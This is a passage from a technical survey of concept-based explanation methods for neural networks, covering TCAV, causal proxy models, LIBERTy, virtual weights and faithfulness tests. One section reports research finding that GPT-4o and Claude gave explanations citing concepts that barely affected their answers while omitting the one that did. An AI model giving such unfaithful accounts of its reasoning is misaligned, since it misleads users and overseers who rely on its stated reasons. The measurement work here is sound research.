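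Something similar may have happened when Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict only "positive" or "negative". TCAV's error for size fell to 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the single average, while its error for direction stayed at 1.00. TCAV would produce this pattern if its scores were close to zero and most edits hardly changed the output. Matching still had the lowest error for size, at 0.19.

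### A second model that learns the edits

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, including several of CEBaB's creators, responded with *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which trains a second network to predict a concept's effect on a single text. This causal proxy model, $P$, learns to imitate the network to be explained, $N$. On an ordinary review, $P$ must give the same output as $N$. When $P$ receives the same review plus a marker for an edit, such as "food becomes negative", it must give the output that $N$ gives for the edited review. Once trained, $P$ can predict the effect of an edit without the edited text.

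In another version, the researchers reserve part of $P$'s activations for each concept. To simulate bad food in a review, they replace the "food" part of its activations with the same part from any other review with bad food. During training, $P$ gets information about the edit only through this part, so it has to store the relevant information about food there. The researchers can then trace how the concept affects a particular prediction.

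There were two sets of training examples, 19,684 pairs involving human rewrites and 74,574 pairs made by matching real reviews on their aspect labels. Both versions of the proxy achieved the best results on CEBaB at the time with either set. The success with matched reviews matters more in practice because few datasets include thousands of rewrites.

Unlike the single average and TCAV, the proxy accounts for both the particular text and the direction of the change. But it is a separate network, so its internal workings explain $N$ only to the extent that it imitates $N$ accurately. Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by replacing $N$ with the proxy, since it predicted ratings about as well.

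### Edits with consequences

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that a person who rewrites a review is guessing what the text would have been. They instead generate texts from equations that determine how concepts influence one another in each of three tasks. In the task of screening job applicants, for example, gender influences education and work experience. GPT-4o turns each set of concept values into a text of about 300 words. To change a concept, they set its new value, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same narrative template and background details.

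LIBERTy defines a concept's effect differently from CEBaB. If changing an applicant's gender also changes the work experience in the text, LIBERTy's effect includes the model's reaction to both changes. Suppose the change in gender alone would lower a score by 0.1 and the change in experience would lower it by a further 0.3. The effect in LIBERTy is then −0.4, whereas editing only the gender would give −0.1. Both values are correct under their own definitions, so an analyst who compares a single-text effect from one dataset with an average from the other could find a disagreement caused only by the difference in definitions.

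This difference changed which method did best. On CEBaB, asking a language model to rewrite the text predicted effects better than matching did. On LIBERTy, rewriting ranked two concept changes correctly in 49% of comparisons on single texts, while the best form of matching did so in 74%. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit short reviews much as people do.

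Unlike CEBaB, LIBERTy also tests methods on averages over many texts, the level for which ConceptSHAP was designed. Toker and colleagues ranked the concepts in each dataset by their average effects and checked how many pairs of concepts each method put in the right order. ConceptSHAP got 44%, 33% and 45% right on the three datasets, where a random order would get about half. The best form of matching got between 78% and 88%. ConceptSHAP's poor results on CEBaB were therefore not only due to its use on single texts. As in the bicycle example, it measures how much a concept helps to predict the model's answers, which can differ from the effect of changing the concept.

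The best method for single texts was not always the best for averages. When GPT-4o screened applicants, the form of matching that did best overall scored highest on single texts, with 65% against 60% to 63% for the other five methods. It scored lowest at ranking concepts over the whole dataset, with 64% against 75% to 79%. The dataset has only eight concepts, which form 28 pairs, so the gap between 64% and 79% is four pairs. Averaged over all five explained models, the same form of matching scored highest at both levels on this task. A method's benchmark result at one level is therefore some guide to its result at the other, but it can be wrong for a particular model.

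In some cases, averaging obscured little about the effects on individual texts. Toker and colleagues list the top three concepts for each of three combinations of model and dataset, ranked by the absolute value of the average effect. Their sensitivity scores instead average the absolute values of the effects on each text. Both rankings give the same three concepts in the same order for all three combinations. For GPT-4o's screening of applicants, these are work experience, education and race. If the same change had often had opposite effects on different texts, as it does for the sports bars and bistros, the two rankings could have differed.

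### Effects per question and per dataset

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues measured concept effects to check the reasons that language models give for their answers. They used GPT-4o to change or remove one concept at a time in a question, and recorded how the distribution of a model's answers over 50 attempts shifted. They measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distribution stays the same and positive otherwise, so it gives the size of the shift but not its direction. They also counted how often the model's written explanations cited each concept as a reason. The correlation between the concepts' effects and these counts is the faithfulness score for that question, and the mean over questions is the score for the dataset.

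On a dataset of 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. These scores don't show how results differ between questions, so a user who saw only them might conclude that GPT-4o's explanations are moderately reliable throughout. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which of them was incompetent. GPT-4o's results for the three concepts in this question were as follows.

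| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question could not be settled, but when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who had asked for help. In its explanations, GPT-4o never cited wealth and always cited a concept that had almost no effect on its answer. The faithfulness score was −0.34. Matton and colleagues conclude that safety training probably contributed to the cautious answer, although GPT-4o attributed it to the ambiguity of the question.

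Even the scores for single questions partly depend on the rest of the dataset. A separate correlation for each question would be unreliable with so few concepts, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes scores are similar across questions and pulls each one towards the others. The ordinary correlation, calculated from the rounded numbers in the table, is −0.50, lower than the reported −0.34. Claude's three effects on this question were all 0.03, which leaves almost nothing to correlate, so its reported score of 0.45 must come largely from other questions. Pooling reduces noise but also makes unusual questions look more typical than they are. The uncertainty remains large, with a 90% interval for GPT-4o's score from −0.92 to 0.28.

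A second dataset consisted of 30 medical exam questions. Claude scored 0.30 overall and −0.27 on a question about a teenager who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, but Claude never cited it in its explanations. Claude almost always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

### One prompt's graph and the weights behind it

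The same gap appears when researchers trace a language model's computation from one feature to another. They often use a transcoder, a small network that imitates part of a layer with sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder. An attribution graph then shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. If feature $s$ acts directly on a later feature $t$, its contribution is

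$$A_{s \to t}(x) = a_s(x)\,V_{st}, \qquad V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t .$$

Here $a_s(x)$ is the activation of $s$ on the prompt, $d_s$ is the direction in which $s$ writes its output, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The graph contains contributions, which change with $a_s(x)$, while $V_{st}$, often called a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt. This is the earlier case of a fixed class weight and a varying amount of a concept. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same formula for image models and calls the two factors input-dependent and input-invariant. Features can also affect each other through attention, which moves information between words. Those paths have no single fixed weight because the attention pattern changes with the prompt.

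*Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the graph for the prompt "The team completed all" with the virtual weights of a feature that responds to the word "all". Two strong links in the graph were also among the largest virtual weights, while other links depended on the preceding words. For another feature, the words with the largest virtual weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which had no apparent connection with what activated the feature.

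Such links can arise because a model has more features than dimensions to store them in. For example, three features in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart. If they are spaced this way and each reads and writes along its own direction with length 1, every pair has a virtual weight of $\cos 120° = -0.5$. If only one feature is ever active at a time, none of these links affects the output, but judging by the weights alone, each feature would appear to suppress the other two. Researchers call this kind of link interference.

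One way to filter out interference is to take into account how often the two features are active together. Two such averages are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The first is the average contribution of $s$ to $t$ over all cases, counting the contribution as zero when $t$ is inactive. The second gives more weight to cases in which $t$ is strongly active. Suppose one link has a weight of 10, but its features are never active together. Another has a weight of 0.5, and its features are both active in two of four cases, with $a_s = 2$ each time and $a_t = 1$ and 3. The link with weight 10 scores 0 on both averages, while the other scores 0.5 on the first average and 1 on the second.

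These averages describe how the model uses its weights on a particular collection of texts, so a different collection can change the ranking. They also miss suppression when $s$ always prevents $t$ from becoming active. The two are then never active together and the link scores 0, although $t$ would behave differently without the link. A prompt's graph that includes only active features also misses this suppression, much as Visual-TCAV could not assign an attribution to a missing letter tag.

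### Large weights that do harm

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) directly tested whether large virtual weights matter. They trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between words (many of them fragments), positions, features and outputs. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions". That fragment never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make the predictions worse.

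Two averages over the data describe each weight's effect. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the output probabilities, in either direction. Helpfulness is how much the model's prediction error would rise without the weight, and is negative for a harmful one. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model usually outweighed it. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved the correct "E" up to second place.

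A weight's helpfulness is an average over many words. Turner and colleagues note that a single weight typically helps on some words and hurts on others, so they needed a great deal of text to determine whether it helped or hurt on average. A weight that helps on average may therefore have contributed to the mistake an analyst wants to explain.

Large weights can be informative or misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the expected characters and character fragments. For a feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text. But position also reached the feature through attention, and the two inputs almost cancelled, so their total was nearly constant. The weights from line breaks and spaces better explained when the feature became active, even though they ranked much lower or were negative.

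Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, the unit used for such errors, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 48% of the weights had a positive average helpfulness. Even after a severe cut, a single-layer model would still have tens of millions of weights to interpret. Difficulties like these were the original reason for studying one prompt at a time. In a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same research group had found many virtual weights whose two features were never active together in millions of words. It had not measured whether those weights affected the model's predictions.

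## How to check whether a disagreement is real

Suppose a concept has a TCAV score of 0.9 for a class but a strongly negative score on one of the class's photographs. The photograph may be unusual, or the two scores may rest on different concept vectors, layers, measures or baselines. To find out, an analyst can first check that both scores refer to the same concept, then check that they measure the same thing, and then test them against the network's behaviour. The order matters because removing one concept cannot show whether a score for another concept is correct.

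### One name, two concepts

A concept's name can stand for different directions if the example pictures come from different collections. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each collection, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of concept labels that reproduced the network's predictions as closely as possible, with a penalty that favoured short explanations. The top concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was a top concept for "corn field" only with Pascal.

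Each collection supplied both the concept labels and the pictures whose predictions the sum had to match, so either could have caused these differences. To isolate the concepts, the researchers then learned CAVs for the same 32 concepts from each collection. The classifiers recognised the concepts well, with average scores of 92 and 88, where guessing gives 50 and perfection 100. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

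Accurate classifiers can differ this much when a concept tends to appear alongside different things in each collection. Suppose one activation responds to dogs and another to outdoor scenes. If the dogs in one collection are mostly outdoors and those in the other mostly indoors, the two CAVs for "dog" might be (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with a cosine similarity of 0.28. If the "park" logit depends only on the outdoor activation, with a gradient of (0, 1), its sensitivity to "dog" is +0.6 with the first vector and −0.6 with the second. An analyst who used one vector for the class and the other for a photograph would find opposite signs, even though the dog activation doesn't affect the logit.

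The instance-wise and class-wise attributions should use the same concept activation vector (CAV), and the analyst should repeat the comparison with concept pictures from another source. Retraining the CAV against new random pictures reveals sampling noise, but not whether the result depends on the choice of concept pictures, because those stay the same in every run. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept pictures that resemble the network's training data.

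They also recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network detects the bed and infers the bedroom from it, which is doubtful if beds are harder to detect than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts and compared them with the scene network. On a measure of precision that allows for how common each property is, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. All five concepts in one explanation of "bathroom", including the toilet and the bathtub, were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A poor result is only a reason to doubt that the network uses a concept, because a linear classifier may miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

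### Layers and neighbouring concepts

The example pictures can stay the same and the concept still change, because each layer has its own CAV. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, ask when two such vectors are equivalent. If $F$ turns the activations $a$ of an earlier layer into those of a later one, the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equivalent when

$$F(a + v_1) = F(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every input.}$$

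This fails even for a function as simple as $F(a) = a^2$. Adding 1 to the earlier activation raises the later one by 3 if $a = 1$ and by 5 if $a = 2$, so no fixed step in the later layer matches it in both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that equivalence requires $F$ to be linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along $v_1$. A trained network is unlikely to meet that condition. In a ResNet-50, they searched for the later-layer vector that best matched an earlier-layer vector for stripes, and a mismatch remained.

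TCAV scores can contradict each other across layers. The Elements dataset, which consists of pictures of coloured, textured shapes, was made so that it would be known what each class depends on. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50, stripes appeared to support "tiger" and "leopard" near the end of the network but to have no effect in earlier layers.

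To measure how common such conflicts are, they calculated the share $q$ of layers in which a concept's score was higher than the average for random CAVs, and defined consistency as $|2q - 1|$. It is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. Consistency averaged 0.87 across 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, so about 93% of layers fell on the same side on average. However, 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less, so at least a quarter of their layers disagreed with the rest. An image score from one layer and a class score from another can therefore have opposite signs for reasons unrelated to the image. If the image and class scores disagree in the same way at several layers, the disagreement is more likely to be real.

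A CAV can also mix related concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on shapes whose colours were random, and another on a version in which only triangles could be red. In the second network, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar. "Red" also received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although that class is defined only by stripes and shape. Because the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, the researchers think it probably didn't use colour, and they call the score misleading.

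The conclusion may be right, but perfect accuracy doesn't establish it. Every red shape in training was a triangle, so the network may have learned to raise the triangle logit for red shapes while still recognising triangles of other colours. Recolouring the same striped triangle and recording the logit would show whether the network uses colour or the CAV is mixed.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in an image. In one experiment, CAVs learned from pictures with stripes only on the left represented "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. Such a CAV could give a photograph a low score simply because its stripes are on the right. For convolutional networks, the analyst can check for this by calculating the length of the CAV's components at each position in the image. Roughly equal lengths suggest that position has little effect.

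The choice of images without the concept also affects a CAV's accuracy. In a test on skin lesions, CAVs for medical features such as streaks reached only 50% to 65% accuracy when Nicolson and colleagues used random lesions as the negative examples. Using lesions that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to between 60% and 75%. CAVs for possible distractions, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80% to 90%. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, so a disagreement between an image and its class based on such a vector isn't worth investigating. The researchers also suggest checking relations that should hold by definition. For example, the vectors for regular and irregular streaks should be dissimilar.

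### What a single vector for all layers changes

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the dependence on the layer. The method compresses each layer's CAV to a common size, trains a small network to bring the vectors for the same concept closer together, and merges them into a single global vector. It then maps this vector back into each layer, where the analyst calculates TCAV scores as usual.

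The scores become steadier across layers. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019 and the average score fell from 0.46 to 0.37. For "zigzagged", the standard deviation fell from 0.232 to 0.027 and the average from 0.65 to 0.50.

The TCAV scores vary less across layers partly because the training penalises that variance. When training the part that merges the vectors, He and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two penalties. One is the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, which has three times the weight of the other, a penalty that keeps the vectors close to the originals. The lower variance is therefore not evidence that the new scores describe the network better. If a concept really has opposite effects at two layers, the method will tend to hide that.

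In a more informative test, the researchers altered the example pictures for "dotted" so that their activations at one layer resembled those of striped pictures. The ordinary TCAV score at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the global vector rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the scores rose by 62% and 43% respectively, so the global vector reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The method is also useful for comparing a photograph with its class, because both scores can use one concept definition throughout the network. The removal tests described below assess whether that definition is better.

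### The same measure at both levels

Once the concept is fixed, the instance-wise and class-wise scores should use the same measure, either sensitivity or contribution, and the same baseline. The class-wise score then summarizes the instance-wise scores, and any remaining gap comes from the aggregation rule or from real variation between images. A plot of all the image scores shows which is responsible.

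The earlier class, with 90 sensitivities of +0.01 and 10 of −5, has a high TCAV score but a negative mean. The plot would show a narrow peak just above zero and a small group far below it. A photograph in the small group has a negative sensitivity, which conflicts with the high TCAV score but matches the sign of the mean. The next step is to check what those 10 photographs have in common.

An analyst also needs to know how large an image's score could be by chance. Schrouff and colleagues resampled the example images 100 times, each time training one CAV with the correct labels and ten with shuffled labels. They accepted a concept only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled CAVs classified new images as well as the correct one. An analyst can use the same CAVs to check a single image. If its scores from the correct and shuffled CAVs overlap, there is no good evidence that the concept matters to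 the model's prediction for that image, and the image's apparent disagreement with the class may be noise.

### Removing concepts and recording the output

Scores that pass these checks may still be wrong about the network. The deletion, insertion and fidelity tests of Fel and colleagues, which the report has so far applied only to the penultimate layer, can help detect this. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a logit of 6. The deletion test removes concepts one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. A correct ranking gives logits of 6, 3, 1, 0, and the reverse ranking gives 6, 5, 3, 0. The score is the area under this curve, and smaller is better. The insertion test adds concepts in the same order, so the correct ranking gives 0, 3, 5, 6, and a larger area is better.

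Both tests check only the order of the scores. The fidelity test, which removes random groups of concepts, also uses the scores' relative sizes. But its result is a correlation, which stays the same if every score is multiplied by ten, so even a perfect result does not show that removing a concept with a score of 3 lowers the model's output by 3.

Each test should match the level of the score it checks, whether instance or class. In the earlier class of 100 car photographs, 10 show a steering wheel that contributes 3.0, 80 show wheels that contribute 2.0 in total, and 90 show a window that contributes 1.2. If the contributions add up, removing each concept has the following effects.

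| Concept removed | Class-wise score (mean contribution) | Mean fall over all 100 photographs | Fall in a photograph from the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Window | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Steering wheel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The class-wise scores exactly predict the changes across the class, but they rank the concepts in the wrong order for the photograph from the driver's seat. The photograph's own scores pass the test on that photograph but would fail it on the class. When each set of scores passes the test on its own target, as here, the disagreement is real because the two sets correctly measure different things.

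A method that ranks concepts separately for each image will also look better in a deletion test than one with a single class-wide ranking, even if both are correct. Removing the class's top concept from all 100 photographs lowers the mean logit from 2.98 to 1.38, while removing each photograph's own top concept lowers it from 2.98 to 0.96.

The meaning of "remove" needs fixing too. Fel and colleagues set a concept's amount to zero. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, make the smallest change to the activations that leaves nothing along the concept's direction $v$:

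$$a' = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{v \cdot v}\,v .$$

In the earlier factorisation example, the image had activations (4, 1, 3), made up of two units of stripes (2, 0, 1) and one of grass (0, 1, 1), and the zebra weights were (1.5, 0.5, 0). Setting the amount of stripes to zero leaves (0, 1, 1), and the logit falls by 6, from 6.5 to 0.5. The formula instead gives (−0.4, 1, 0.8), and the logit falls by 6.6. The formula removes more than two units of stripes because the stripes and grass directions overlap. It also makes one activation negative, which is impossible in many layers, so the network's response may not reflect its normal behaviour.

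Li, Jin and colleagues also tested seven measures of faithfulness for concepts in language models. The measures differ in whether they push the model slightly towards a concept or remove the concept entirely, and in how they record the change in output. Among other things, the researchers required that repeating a measurement on the same concepts give nearly the same results, with a correlation of at least 0.9. They rejected one measure, the effect of a slight push on the model's training loss, as unreliable.

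All seven measures are averages over many inputs, so none can confirm a score for a single text. Some keep the sign of the change, so positive and negative effects can cancel, as they do for the riders in the bicycle class. The measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids this because it is never negative.

Fel and colleagues ran their three tests at several depths of a ResNet50, with eight ways of scoring concepts. On average, the results were better at later layers. This supports scoring concepts at a late layer, but the improvement may be partly due to the remaining calculation being simpler there. When only a weighted sum is left, several methods pass these tests by definition.

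### Why the tests themselves disagree

An explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this to three choices that every test involves: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. The paper describes eight published tests in terms of these choices. Some check whether scores predict how much the output changes, some whether removing the top features lowers the output, and some whether the top features are enough on their own.

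Tests that compare explanations can provably rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In one example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign importance to the four features, and the tests that need a short list use each explanation's two most important features.

| Top two features in the explanation | Mean squared error in predicting the four falls (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
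|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the score falls from 20 to 1 when only features 1 and 2 remain. This can happen because the features interact. If their effects added up, an explanation that listed the true effects would do best on all three tests, as happens with concepts at the penultimate layer.

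Shanklin and colleagues think a "faithful" explanation is one that makes an accurate claim about the model. A list of scores doesn't determine what that claim is, so it has to be settled by the purpose of the explanation, and they don't think researchers should look for one correct test. They discuss the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 together, but not separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. But correcting either of the two combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. The notice would give an applicant whose credit use had been misreported no hint to check it.

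Their analysis covers scores for input features on single cases, but concept tests involve the same choices. A class-wise score also requires deciding which inputs to include and how to combine their results. An analyst should therefore write down what a score is supposed to predict before treating a failed test as evidence against it. Examples are "removing stripes from this photograph lowers the zebra logit by 3" and "removing stripes from all zebra photographs lowers the mean logit by 2".

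Results can also vary between concepts, so a good result for one doesn't guarantee a good result for another. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) checked two systems that detect concepts in photographs of the retina by altering regions of each photograph and recording how the detected concepts changed. A segmentation model located the concepts more accurately, but a vision-language model gave more faithful results for blood vessels and was more stable under some kinds of image defect. These checks test how concepts are detected, so a removal test is still needed to show whether a diagnosis depends on a concept.

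### Agreement can be wrong

It is risky to leave agreement between the two levels untested, as Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) show with an experiment in *Cause and Effect*. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photographs, where every cat picture had the caption "cat" written into it and every dog picture had the caption "dog". They then calculated the sensitivity of the "dog" output to the concept "caption reading cat", using new pictures that combined both animals with both captions.

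The sensitivity was positive on every picture, although the caption "cat" had never appeared with a dog in training. The TCAV score would therefore be 1, and the instance-wise and class-wise attributions would both suggest that the caption "cat" supports the class "dog".

The researchers' own method gave the opposite result. They copied the part of the network after the chosen layer, retrained the copy to detect the caption, and compared its output with the original network's on the same pictures. The copy almost never detected the caption "cat" in pictures that the network classified as dogs. This incompatibility scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Since the test pictures included all four combinations of animal and caption, such a strong relationship suggests that the network was using the captions.

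Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili conclude that these derivatives are not a reliable explanation. They got similar results when they replaced the linear concept classifier with a more flexible one, so the CAV's linearity is probably not the only cause. The concept classifiers may have learned to detect captions in general, which all the dog pictures had. Alternatively, a tiny change in the activations may have a different effect from changing the whole word. Learning a vector for "cat" against "dog" captions would test the first explanation. Swapping the caption on the same dog photograph and recording the "dog" logit would measure the caption's effect directly, without a concept vector.

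### Do people predict the network better with both levels?

Another way to check explanations is to test whether people can use them to predict what a network will do. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess, for each of 40 images, whether an image classifier's top answer would be "zebra". Many of the images were borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. Everyone received basic facts about the network and a few sample predictions. One group received nothing else, a second also saw class-wise concept scores, and a third saw those plus the concept scores for each image.

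| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy | Agreement between participants (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Class-wise | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Class-wise and instance-wise | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Class-wise scores did not help and may have done slight harm, though the evidence for that is weak ($p = 0.03$ before any correction for multiple comparisons). Adding the image scores clearly helped. The gain was largest on images that the network classified as most people did, where accuracy rose from 0.66 without explanations to 0.84. On the 11 images that the network got wrong, where someone would most need an explanation, accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, which could be due to chance.

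No group saw the image scores alone, so the study cannot show whether the class-wise scores contributed to the 0.82. They may have, since some participants reported using them to decide how much weight to give each image score. The task also favoured image scores because every question was about a single image, and Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have been a good test of class-wise explanations. A fairer test would include questions about the class, such as how much the network's accuracy on zebras would fall if the stripes were removed from all the photographs.

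Participants may also have been able to infer the network's answer from the size of the image scores alone. The scores are based on changes in the predicted probability of "zebra", so when that probability is very low, they tend to be close to zero for every concept. This was the case for the zebra–donkey cross, which the network did not classify as a zebra. Participants could have learned to answer "not zebra" whenever all the scores were small, without considering stripes or the shape of a horse. Some wondered whether they could read the scores this way. Testing another group with the same scores but no concept names would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.
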